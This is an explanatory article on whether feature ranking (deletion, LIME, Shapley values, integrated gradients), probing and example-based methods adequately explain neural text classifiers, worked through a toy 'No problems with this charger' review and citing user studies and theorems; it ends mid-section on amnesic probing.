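# Whether combining feature ranking, probing and example-based explanations adequately explains a text classifier

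## What it means to explain a text classifier adequately

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels. Text classifiers filter spam, sort product reviews into positive and negative, flag hate speech and screen résumés. Many are neural networks, which return a label and a probability but no reasons. Researchers have therefore developed "post-hoc" methods, which explain a trained classifier without changing it. Feature ranking scores the words of a text by their effect on the output. Probing trains a small separate model to predict some property of a text, such as negation, from the numbers inside the classifier. Example-based explanations present training texts that resemble the input or influenced the prediction. Each method leaves gaps, so people often combine them, but the combination may improve on each method alone and still not explain the classifier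 adequately.

### From words to a probability

Take the review "No problems with this charger", and suppose that a classifier rates it positive with probability 0.8.

To get there, the classifier splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens, so that after a few layers the numbers at the position of "problems" can also depend on the "No" in front of it. The list of numbers that the network computes for the text at a given layer is the text's representation at that layer. From the last representation the classifier computes one score per label, s₊ for positive and s₋ for negative, and converts the scores into a probability:

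p(positive) = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A probability of 0.8 means that s₊ exceeds s₋ by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Very different computations can produce the same 1.39. One classifier might combine "No" with "problems" to detect the absence of a fault. Another might ignore negation and give a high score because most charger reviews in its training data happened to be favourable. That link between chargers and favourable reviews would be a spurious pattern, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. An explanation is of little use here unless it helps a reader distinguish these two classifiers.

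Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sort explanation methods by the question each one answers. For feature ranking, the question is which of the five words moved the probability towards 0.8, and by how much. For probing, it is whether the representation contains a particular piece of information, such as the presence of a negation in the review. For example-based explanations, it is which training reviews resemble this one inside the classifier, or pushed the classifier towards this rating. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, class feature ranking as local (about one prediction) and probing as global (about the model in general). A successful probe for negation therefore does not show whether negation contributed to the 0.8.

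### Four standards

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticized papers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without defining the word. It argued that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should set a clear objective and show that the explanation achieves it. Four objectives cover most of what people want from an explanation of a classifier: faithfulness, simulatability, usefulness for finding faults, and support for good decisions.

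Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier computes. If a ranking puts "No" on top while the classifier really relied on "charger", the ranking is unfaithful, however sensible it looks. The difficulty is that testers have no answer key. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

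- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of near-identical cases should then match.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This licenses the common test of deleting the top-ranked words to see whether the prediction changes.

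The last of these fits the charger review badly, since "No" matters there mostly because it negates "problems". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models that explain their own outputs, partly because such a model may still predict a sentiment after a tester removes every sentiment-bearing word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

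Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it goes wrong. They therefore wanted to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no question, so that a method could be called "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, either on a given model and task or within a given region of inputs. This graded view is still in use, for example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), but the field has no agreed way to measure degrees of faithfulness.

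Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output on new or altered inputs, so measuring it requires testing people rather than having an answer key. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, its output and an explanation, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the counterfactual task by showing participants an edited input and asking them to predict the model's output. For the charger review, a participant would see the 0.8 and its explanation, and then predict the rating of "Problems with this charger".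 In the forward task, Hase and Bansal used different texts for explanation and testing, because many explanations reveal the output.

A person can pass such tests using an unfaithful explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could match the model's predictions fairly well even though the model never uses race.

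Usefulness for finding faults is closer to developers' daily work. Doshi-Velez and Kim would measure it by checking whether an explanation helps real users doing the real task identify more errors. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of faults in hiring software. One hospital's system accepted only candidates with computer programming experience, although the job was entering patient data. Another system rejected applicants for a clerk's post who had not mentioned floor-buffing. Standard fairness metrics would not have covered floor-buffing, because they measure only attributes that someone thought of beforehand.

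Finally, an explanation can help people make good decisions, accepting the classifier's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites one study in which explanations sometimes increased people's uncritical reliance on automated advice, and another in which highlighted regions on chest X-rays made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone.

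Explanations that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and decide better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

### Why plausibility is not a fifth

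Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Almost any English speaker would approve of a ranking with "No" and "problems" at the top because it matches how they read the sentence, so their approval is evidence about them rather than the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

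Experiments support this. Hase and Bansal collected ratings of explanation quality alongside their simulation tests and did not find that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar for fluency, although they studied question answering and used a language model in place of a human predictor. A stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the predictor's exact-match score by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model explained. When another language model rewrote the selected evidence as smoother prose, the gain shrank to about 2 points. Persuasive explanations can also hide errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which people found language models' explanations convincing even when the predictions were wrong.

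Some researchers, such as Sun, treat plausibility as one of three dimensions of quality, alongside faithfulness and utility. An explanation that nobody can follow is unhelpful, but the simulation and decision tests would already show this, so plausibility does not need a separate score.

### Better than one method, or good enough

A combination of explanation methods *mitigates* their shortcomings if it scores higher than the best single method it contains. It is *adequate* only if it also reaches a level set in advance for a stated purpose. Let S(C) be the combination's score on one of the four standards, S(Mᵢ) the score of each method alone, and T the required level. Mitigation requires S(C) > max S(Mᵢ), and adequacy also requires S(C) ≥ T.

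Combining explanation methods can improve on each method alone and still not explain a classifier adequately. Suppose that a company plants known faults in its review classifier and decides, before testing, that a developer must find 90 percent of them. The developer finds 30 percent with feature ranking alone, 40 percent with example-based explanations alone, and 50 percent with both. A paper could truthfully report that combining the methods helps, but the company should not rely on the combination, because the developer still misses half the faults.

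The combination has to be compared with the best single method, since beating the weaker one, or the average of 35, would give nobody a reason to use both. The required level has to be set before the tests, because almost any result looks acceptable to someone who picks the threshold afterwards. The tests also need enough participants. Hase and Bansal gathered over 2,100 responses from 32 students, and their 95 percent confidence intervals for the effect of a single explanation method were still roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so a study of that size could easily miss a 10-point gain.

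### Adequate for whom

How well an explanation must do, and on which standard, depends on who wants it and why. Calderon and Reichart build their survey around this. A physician needs to understand the prediction for one patient, while a scientist wants the general pattern. A regulator may need to know only that a model performs about equally well on two groups of people, not why it made any single decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the user's time and expertise also matter. Someone at a bedside has moments to take in an explanation, while someone auditing a model for discrimination may have hours.

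Some experimental evidence supports this. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning (2024)* compared explanations with different properties across tasks. Faithful explanations worked best for detecting forbidden features, robust ones for counterfactual simulation, and sparse ones for forward simulation under time pressure.

A shop that uses the charger rating to sort its reviews page needs only a rough explanation, or none. A developer deciding whether to retrain the classifier needs to know whether the 0.8 came from the negation or from the word "charger". If the shop delists sellers over these ratings, a seller can reasonably ask for a much fuller explanation. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for describing explanation methods, likewise makes the choice between an explanation added after training and a model designed to be interpretable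 depend on the question, the evidence and the consequences of error.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. Such explanations "must be wrong", she argues, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and since users cannot tell which ones, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Adding an explanation also gives people two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She recommends using models that are interpretable by design. By her account, COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes.

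*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives the objection some mathematical support. The paper considers all the functions a model could be, given its prediction at one point, and defines an explanation as informative if it narrows them to a less complex set. It measures a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise. Several popular methods fail this test when the model may be arbitrarily complicated. For example, explanations based on gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each input) are uninformative if the model is known only to be differentiable. They become informative if the model is guaranteed to have low gradients and curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold in a neighbourhood of the point as well. The proofs concern tabular data and one kind of explanation at a time, so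 they do not establish what several kinds together could reveal about a text classifier.

Rudin's remedy, using interpretable models, applies less well to text than her diagnosis does. Her claim that such models lose little accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns, and she grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Raw text seems more like images in this respect. The label "interpretable" also guarantees little. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers considered attention weights, the numbers by which a network weighs its tokens, interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Hatherley and colleagues instead defend approximate explanations, arguing that they can still help a doctor predict a system's behaviour and catch its errors, and so mitigate the black-box problem without solving it.

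Rudin disputes even the hope that explanations will ease the problems black boxes cause. She writes that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that an incomplete explanation may not help with troubleshooting. Much of this disagreement is about the 10 percent of cases in which an explanation is unreliable. If testers could establish for which inputs an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg hoped, a user could rely on it for those inputs and distrust it for others, and 90 percent agreement might be enough even when much is at stake. Otherwise, Rudin's argument holds for any decision in which a single wrong explanation can do serious harm.

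## Ranking the words that drive a prediction

The main feature-ranking methods all compare the classifier's output for the full text with its output for a reduced version of it. The comparisons differ between methods, so two methods can rank the words differently for the same prediction.

The charger review is short enough to do by hand. Leave "with this charger" in place throughout, and let only "no" and "problems" come and go. Suppose that the classifier gives these probabilities of a positive rating:

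| Words present | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "no" alone | 0.45 |
| "problems" alone | 0.2 |
| both | 0.8 |

The word "no" alone barely changes the rating and "problems" alone lowers it sharply, but together they raise it. Below, v(S) is the probability when only the words in the set S are present.

### Deletion

The simplest method removes one word and records how far the probability falls:

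deletion score of word i = v(all words) − v(all words except i)

For "no" this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and for "problems" it is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. A text of n words requires only n + 1 calls to the classifier.

The two scores add up to 0.95, although removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.3. Deleting either word breaks up the phrase "no problems", so both scores include the loss of the phrase. By contrast, scores are too low when words repeat the same point. If a review calls a charger both "great" and "excellent", and either word would be enough for the prediction, deleting one barely changes the probability, so both score about zero.

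A tester can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a neutral mask symbol, or substituting other words that would fit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the meaning of "absent" as a modelling choice that can change the scores, and they want papers to report it.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, looks at many partial texts instead of one per word:

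1. Make altered copies of the text by removing random sets of words.
2. Run each copy through the classifier.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model g to the results and read off its coefficients as the word scores.

The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here z lists which words a copy keeps (zᵢ is 1 if word i is there and 0 if not), f(z) is the classifier's output for that copy, φᵢ is the score of word i, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many words.

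With two words there are only four copies, so the fit can use all of them and drop the penalty. If all four count equally, "no" scores 0.275 and "problems" 0.025. If instead the full text has weight 1, each copy with one word missing has weight ½, and the copy with both missing has weight 1/10, the scores become 0.47 and 0.22. As the last weight shrinks towards zero, they approach the deletion scores of 0.6 and 0.35. So "problems" can look negligible or fairly important depending on which copies count as close to the original, and the classifier doesn't determine that choice.

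The linear model also fits badly. With equal weights, it is off by about 0.16 on all four probabilities, because a sum of two separate effects cannot fall when "problems" appears alone and rise when it follows "no".

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the players are words. Add the words to the text in a random order, note how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and average over all orders:

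φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before i.

Two words can be added in two orders. Adding "no" first changes the probability by 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and adding it second changes it by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which average to 0.275. For "problems" the changes are −0.3 and 0.35, which average to 0.025.

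These scores sum to 0.3, the gap between the classifier's output for the full text and for the text with neither word. This property is called completeness. Sarpong and Commey explain that Shapley values are the only scores that combine it with three others: interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores (linearity). Linearity is useful when a classifier has more than two labels. *Shapley in Context* (2026) points out, for financial text, that a user can subtract one label's Shapley values from another's to see why the classifier chose one over the other.

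Calculating Shapley values exactly for a text of n words takes 2ⁿ outputs, which is 32 for the five-word review and over a million for twenty words. So in practice people use SHAP, a family of methods that mostly approximate Shapley values from a sample of partial texts. One of these methods, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular set of weights and no penalty.

### Integrated gradients

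Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the network. It starts from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software replaces the integral with a sum over, typically, 20 to 300 steps. The scores are complete, like Shapley values.

Words do not come in fractions, so the method works on the lists of numbers that the network looks up for them, and adds up the results for each word. To see what that involves, let a and b be dials that fade in "no" and "problems" from 0 to 1. One smooth function that passes through all four probabilities is

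f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.05a − 0.3b + 0.65ab

Integrated gradients then gives 0.275 and 0.025, the same as Shapley. Changing the last term to 0.65ab³ leaves all four probabilities the same, but the scores become about 0.11 for "no" and 0.19 for "problems", which reverses the ranking. The two functions differ only at settings like "half of 'problems'", which no review can contain. *Shapley in Context* prefers Shapley values for a related reason, which is that turning words into continuous lists of numbers may not preserve the relations among them.

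### Several right answers

| Method | "no" | "problems" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| LIME, with the unequal weights above | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients, with the ab³ term | 0.11 | 0.19 |

None of these rows contains an error. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients splits the credit evenly between the inputs, and with a baseline of (1, 0) it gives it all to the second. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, path and notion of absence, and otherwise reflects those choices.

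A user with a definite question can therefore often pick a method. Someone who wants to know what happens if the word "no" is removed from the seller's review can get the exact answer from the deletion score. Averaging the four rows would not answer any user's question.

More seriously, all four rows leave out the most important fact about this classifier, which is that the two words work as a pair. The size of that effect is

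v(both) − v("no") − v("problems") + v(neither) = 0.8 − 0.45 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.65

The interaction is larger than any score in the table. A second classifier could give 0.5 with neither word, 0.775 with "no" alone, 0.525 with "problems" alone and 0.8 with both. Its interaction would be zero, but its Shapley values would still be 0.275 and 0.025. Given "Problems with this charger", the first classifier returns a clearly negative 0.2 and the second a nearly neutral 0.525. Nobody could tell from the Shapley values which classifier they had, yet in a simulatability test they would have to predict outputs like these.

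### One review or the whole classifier

A developer may want to know which words matter to the classifier in general, rather than in a single text, and the usual shortcut is to average each word's scores across texts. For a classifier of students' remarks, *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) averaged each word's Shapley values over all the remarks, separately for each label, and examined the 20 words with the largest averages in either direction.

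Averaging can cancel real effects. A word that raises the prediction by 0.3 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half averages zero, the same as a word the classifier ignores. Taking absolute values first would avoid this, but the average would no longer show whether the word raises or lowers the prediction.

Sarpong and Commey describe another whole-model ranking, SAGE, a variant of Shapley values that scores a feature by how much it contributes to the model's predictive performance over a dataset. A word could change many outputs and still get a low SAGE score if it moves them the wrong way as often as the right way.

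### Which words, but not why

Rankings find words that matter to the prediction. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) removed words in ranked order until the prediction flipped. For one film review classifier based on the language model BERT, they had to remove 10 percent of the tokens on average when KernelSHAP ranked them, and 58 percent when the order was random.

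A high score for "no" does not show how the classifier uses the word. The classifier may treat it as negating "problems", or it may have learned that reviews opening with "No" tend to be happy ones ("No complaints", "No regrets"). The score is consistent with both explanations, and readers tend to supply their own. The scores alone also cannot explain an odd ranking, such as one in which "problems" counts in a review's favour, which also happens with real review data. Some patterns are not tied to any particular word. If a classifier reacts to the length of a review, or to an even, formal tone, a ranking has to spread that effect over dozens of words, each with a small score.

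Zafar and colleagues also tested stability. They trained pairs of classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting values of the layers on top of the language model. The two classifiers in each pair made nearly the same predictions. For texts on which both agreed, the researchers compared the top quarter of each classifier's ranking, dividing the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in either list. Across 16 combinations of dataset and model, this overlap averaged 65 percent for KernelSHAP and 56 percent for integrated gradients.

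The two classifiers may have come to rely on different words, so this result is not necessarily the fault of the ranking methods. Reviews are repetitive, and a film described as "superb" is usually also described as "moving" in the same paragraph. The test counts against the methods only if equal predictions imply equal reasoning, which is the first of the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified. A second comparison gives stronger evidence against plain gradients. When Zafar and colleagues put random values in the top layers and did no training, the gradient rankings overlapped with those of the trained classifier by 69 percent, slightly more than the 68 percent between two trained classifiers. KernelSHAP did much better, with the overlap falling to 29 percent.

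### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that some rankings can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result covers only some rankings, though people sometimes cite it as proof that feature ranking does not work.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. They also assume that inputs vary continuously and that the class of possible models is reasonably rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. A user who sees the scores for one input may want to know whether slightly increasing some feature would raise or lower the output. Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the output at this input and the output at the baseline, which may be far away. A flexible model's output can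 rise or fall near the input and change elsewhere to compensate, leaving every score unchanged. Two models can therefore have identical scores but respond in opposite ways to the same small increase, so the user can only guess which way the output would move.

This worst-case guarantee shows that such models exist within the class, but not that a given review classifier is one of them. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, nor does it cover deletion scores, which are not complete, but this is no evidence that these methods do better. The paper's experiments use tables and images. For text, the continuity assumption suits integrated gradients, which moves through the network's continuous inputs, better than it suits Shapley values over whole words. Still, the two charger classifiers with the same Shapley values show that something similar can happen with whole words.

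Bilodeau and colleagues propose a simple solution, which is to decide what you want to know and then query the model repeatedly. To see how the classifier treats complaints, for example, someone can type in "Problems with this charger" and read the output, 0.2. This works well for people who already have a question, but many people turn to a ranking because they do not have one yet.

### A test with people

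*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tests SHAP, LIME and Anchor on classifiers that label a document as written by a person or by a machine. This is a harder subject for a user study than sentiment, because people already know roughly which words signal a good review. Anchor is related to the other two methods, but it returns an if-then rule (if these words are present, the label will probably stay the same) instead of a score for each word.

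The 36 participants all had a background in computer science. They saw a detector's decisions on one set of documents, then predicted its decisions on a second set. After studying explanations for the first set, they predicted the detector's decisions on the second set again.

| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 |
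| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 |

No method significantly improved people's predictions, and LIME made them significantly worse. Yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three on every question.

With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit from SHAP. It also had no group that repeated the task without explanations, so practice may account for part of any change. Practice is a less likely explanation for the fall with LIME, since it should improve performance. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that length played a role, because LIME displayed only ten words while SHAP scored every word, but they did not test this.

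LIME also did poorly in automated tests. When the researchers ran it five times on the same document, the agreement between runs was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another test, they mixed sentences written by people and by machines, then checked whether the top-ranked word came from a sentence of the type the detector had named. LIME passed 55 percent of the time, random scores 57 percent and SHAP 69 percent. SHAP clearly led in the automated tests but did not clearly help users. The researchers advised against showing these explanations to untrained people, but recommended SHAP for inspecting models and datasets.

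### Realistic texts, phrases and interactions

Newer methods go after particular weaknesses. One is that LIME and the common versions of SHAP query the classifier with texts that nobody would write, such as "No with this charger". For a detector of machine-written text this could matter a great deal, since missing words may themselves be a clue. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid invented inputs entirely. Their method, DFAX, takes a set of real examples with the classifier's predictions and asks how typical a feature's value is of the predicted class compared with the other classes:

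score of feature s = p(value of s | predicted class) − p(value of s | other classes)

DFAX measures something different from the older methods. If "problems" appears mostly in reviews that the classifier rates negative, it gets a negative score in the charger review too, regardless of how "no" changes its effect there. Because DFAX uses only the predictions, it gives the same word scores for two classifiers that label the examples identically, even if they work differently.

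Another approach is to score larger pieces of text. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users mark out their own phrases and estimates a Shapley value for each. Marking "no problems" as one phrase in the charger review gives it a single score of 0.3, which is accurate and easy to read. Ten people made explanations with the tool, and four experts compared these with the output of two automatic methods. The experts found the hand-made explanations most helpful in 64 percent of comparisons. The study measured only these experts' preferences and did not test whether anyone could use the explanations to predict the model's output. Users also have to know where to draw the boundaries, which is easy for "no problems" but much harder when interacting words are three sentences apart.

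Interaction methods find such combinations automatically, but the number of candidates has been an obstacle. A 100-word review contains 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy channels, and decodes the important combinations from the classifier's responses. It handles around 1,000 words or other inputs, while earlier interaction methods stopped at about 20. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word one score rate "never" and "fails" separately as positive, whereas SPEX identifies the pair.

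SPEX needs about 20,000 calls to the model for a 100-word text. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when several words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually do too, and decision trees are good at learning such patterns. So they fit a set of small trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and read the interactions off the trees. On four tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews 256 to 512 words long, they measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random words were masked. ProxySPEX beat a linear model with one score per word by about 15 to 25 percent. The gap is wider in the charger example, where the best equal-weight linear model accounts for 42 percent of the variation among the four probabilities and adding the interaction accounts for the rest.

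The trees are an approximation. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) added a step that estimates and corrects the trees' errors. They reported lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, some of them text. The correction gets noisier as texts grow longer and combinations larger, so they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, and most reviews are longer than that.

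Better estimates do not make the result easier to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to keep their explanations accurate, and a person cannot take in 200 interacting groups of words as easily as a short ranked list. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that even researchers find complex interactions between words and phrases hard to interpret. It also questions how well SPEX's outputs have been checked against human judgement, since the annotators in that comparison marked relevant passages but no interactions.

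## Probing what the classifier's representations contain

Word rankings don't show whether the classifier treats the "no" in the charger review as a negation. Negation, like tense, formality and length, is a property of the sentence rather than of any single word. An analyst can use probing to look for such properties in the classifier's representations, which are lists of numbers.

### Training a probe

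To probe the charger classifier for negation, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Collect a few thousand reviews and label each by whether it contains a negation. "No problems with this charger" gets a 1, and "Problems with this charger" gets a 0.
2. Freeze the classifier, so that nothing in it changes from here on.
3. Run every review through it and save the representation h at a chosen layer.
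4. Train a small model, the probe, to predict the label from h alone.
5. Measure the probe's accuracy on new reviews.

Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p(negation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction in the space of representations, and the probe's answer depends only on how far along that direction a text lies. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network the property becomes easy to read.

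Linear probes seem well suited to detecting negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the language model Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations of affirmative prompts and their negated counterparts. At the eleventh layer, a single direction separated the two groups almost completely.

The test reviews need to be chosen carefully, because a probe can score well just by detecting "no" if that is the only negating word in the data. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, avoided this problem by keeping the words that signal a property in the training texts out of the test texts. A probe trained on reviews containing "no" and "not" would then be tested on reviews containing "never" and "without".

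### When the probe does the work

Suppose the negation probe is 95 percent accurate. The classifier may have computed whether the review is negated and encoded the result in its representation, where the probe detects it. Or the representation may preserve the individual words, and the probe may have learned to detect negation from them. A powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole text.

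Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that label individual words. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. If the real task is to say whether a negation applies to each word, the control task might label "charger" 1 and "problems" 0 in every review, whatever the context. There is no linguistic pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The measure is

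selectivity = accuracy on the property − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 95 percent on negation and 90 percent on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points. Such a probe can memorize nearly anything, so its 95 percent is weak evidence about the classifier. It would be much stronger evidence if the probe scored only 60 percent on random labels.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, was 26 points and the network's was only 4.5. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the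 first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

Low selectivity can result from the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 percent on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. If word identity is very easy to read from a representation, even a modest probe can use it to look up the labels.

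Researchers still use this check and adapt it to new settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting a representation's position in the chain of reasoning. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among representations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

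However, random labels do not protect against correlated properties. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that really relies on word identity. The problem is worse for a sentiment classifier. Complaints contain many negations ("doesn't work", "never again"), and the classifier is trained to represent sentiment, so a probe for negation can do fairly well by detecting sentiment instead.

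Shen and colleagues reverse the usual probing setup by reconstructing the representation from a list of properties. They then drop one property and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. If dropping negation while keeping sentiment makes no difference, negation adds nothing beyond sentiment. The method also puts properties on a common scale, which probe accuracies do not. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but this does not mean that the speaker shapes the representation more.

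Poor probe accuracy is no easier to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. A linear probe's failure may therefore mean only that the property is stored in a form that linear probes recover poorly. Analysts who switch to a more powerful probe must again ask how much of its accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the representation.

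### Present but unused

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is there. The classifier may never use it.

Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training models on a task for which a property was useless. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of ordinary examples. They then probed both sets of models for tense, using sentences that varied in tense.

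The probes recovered grammatical properties about equally well whether or not those properties had been useful in training. For one type of network, they recovered tense with 82.8 percent accuracy when it had been useless and 82.9 percent when it had been useful, where guessing would give 50 percent. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64 percent. This was still above chance, and about the same whether or not tense could have helped with the task. In an artificial task, the models only had to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the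 "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

These were small networks of an older design, but newer models also retain much information they do not need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that handle both images and text whether a picture contained a particular object. Linear probes of the models' internal states recovered even the colours and materials of unmentioned background objects with near-perfect accuracy. A review classifier built on a large language model probably retains just as much about its reviews. It may represent negation only because the underlying language model learned to, while basing its rating on the word "charger".

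### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by removing it. They train a linear probe and delete its direction w from every representation:

h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

They then train a new probe on what is left, delete its direction too, and repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They run the rest of the network on the altered representation and see how its predictions change. Because any damage to a representation can hurt predictions, they also delete the same number of random directions for comparison.

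Suppose deleting the negation directions lowers the charger review's rating from 0.8 to 0.3, while deleting random directions lowers it only to 0.78. The classifier must then have relied on something in the negation directions, which an ordinary probe could not have shown.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's word predictions, which were about 94 percent accurate before they removed any property. The table shows three of the six properties they tested.

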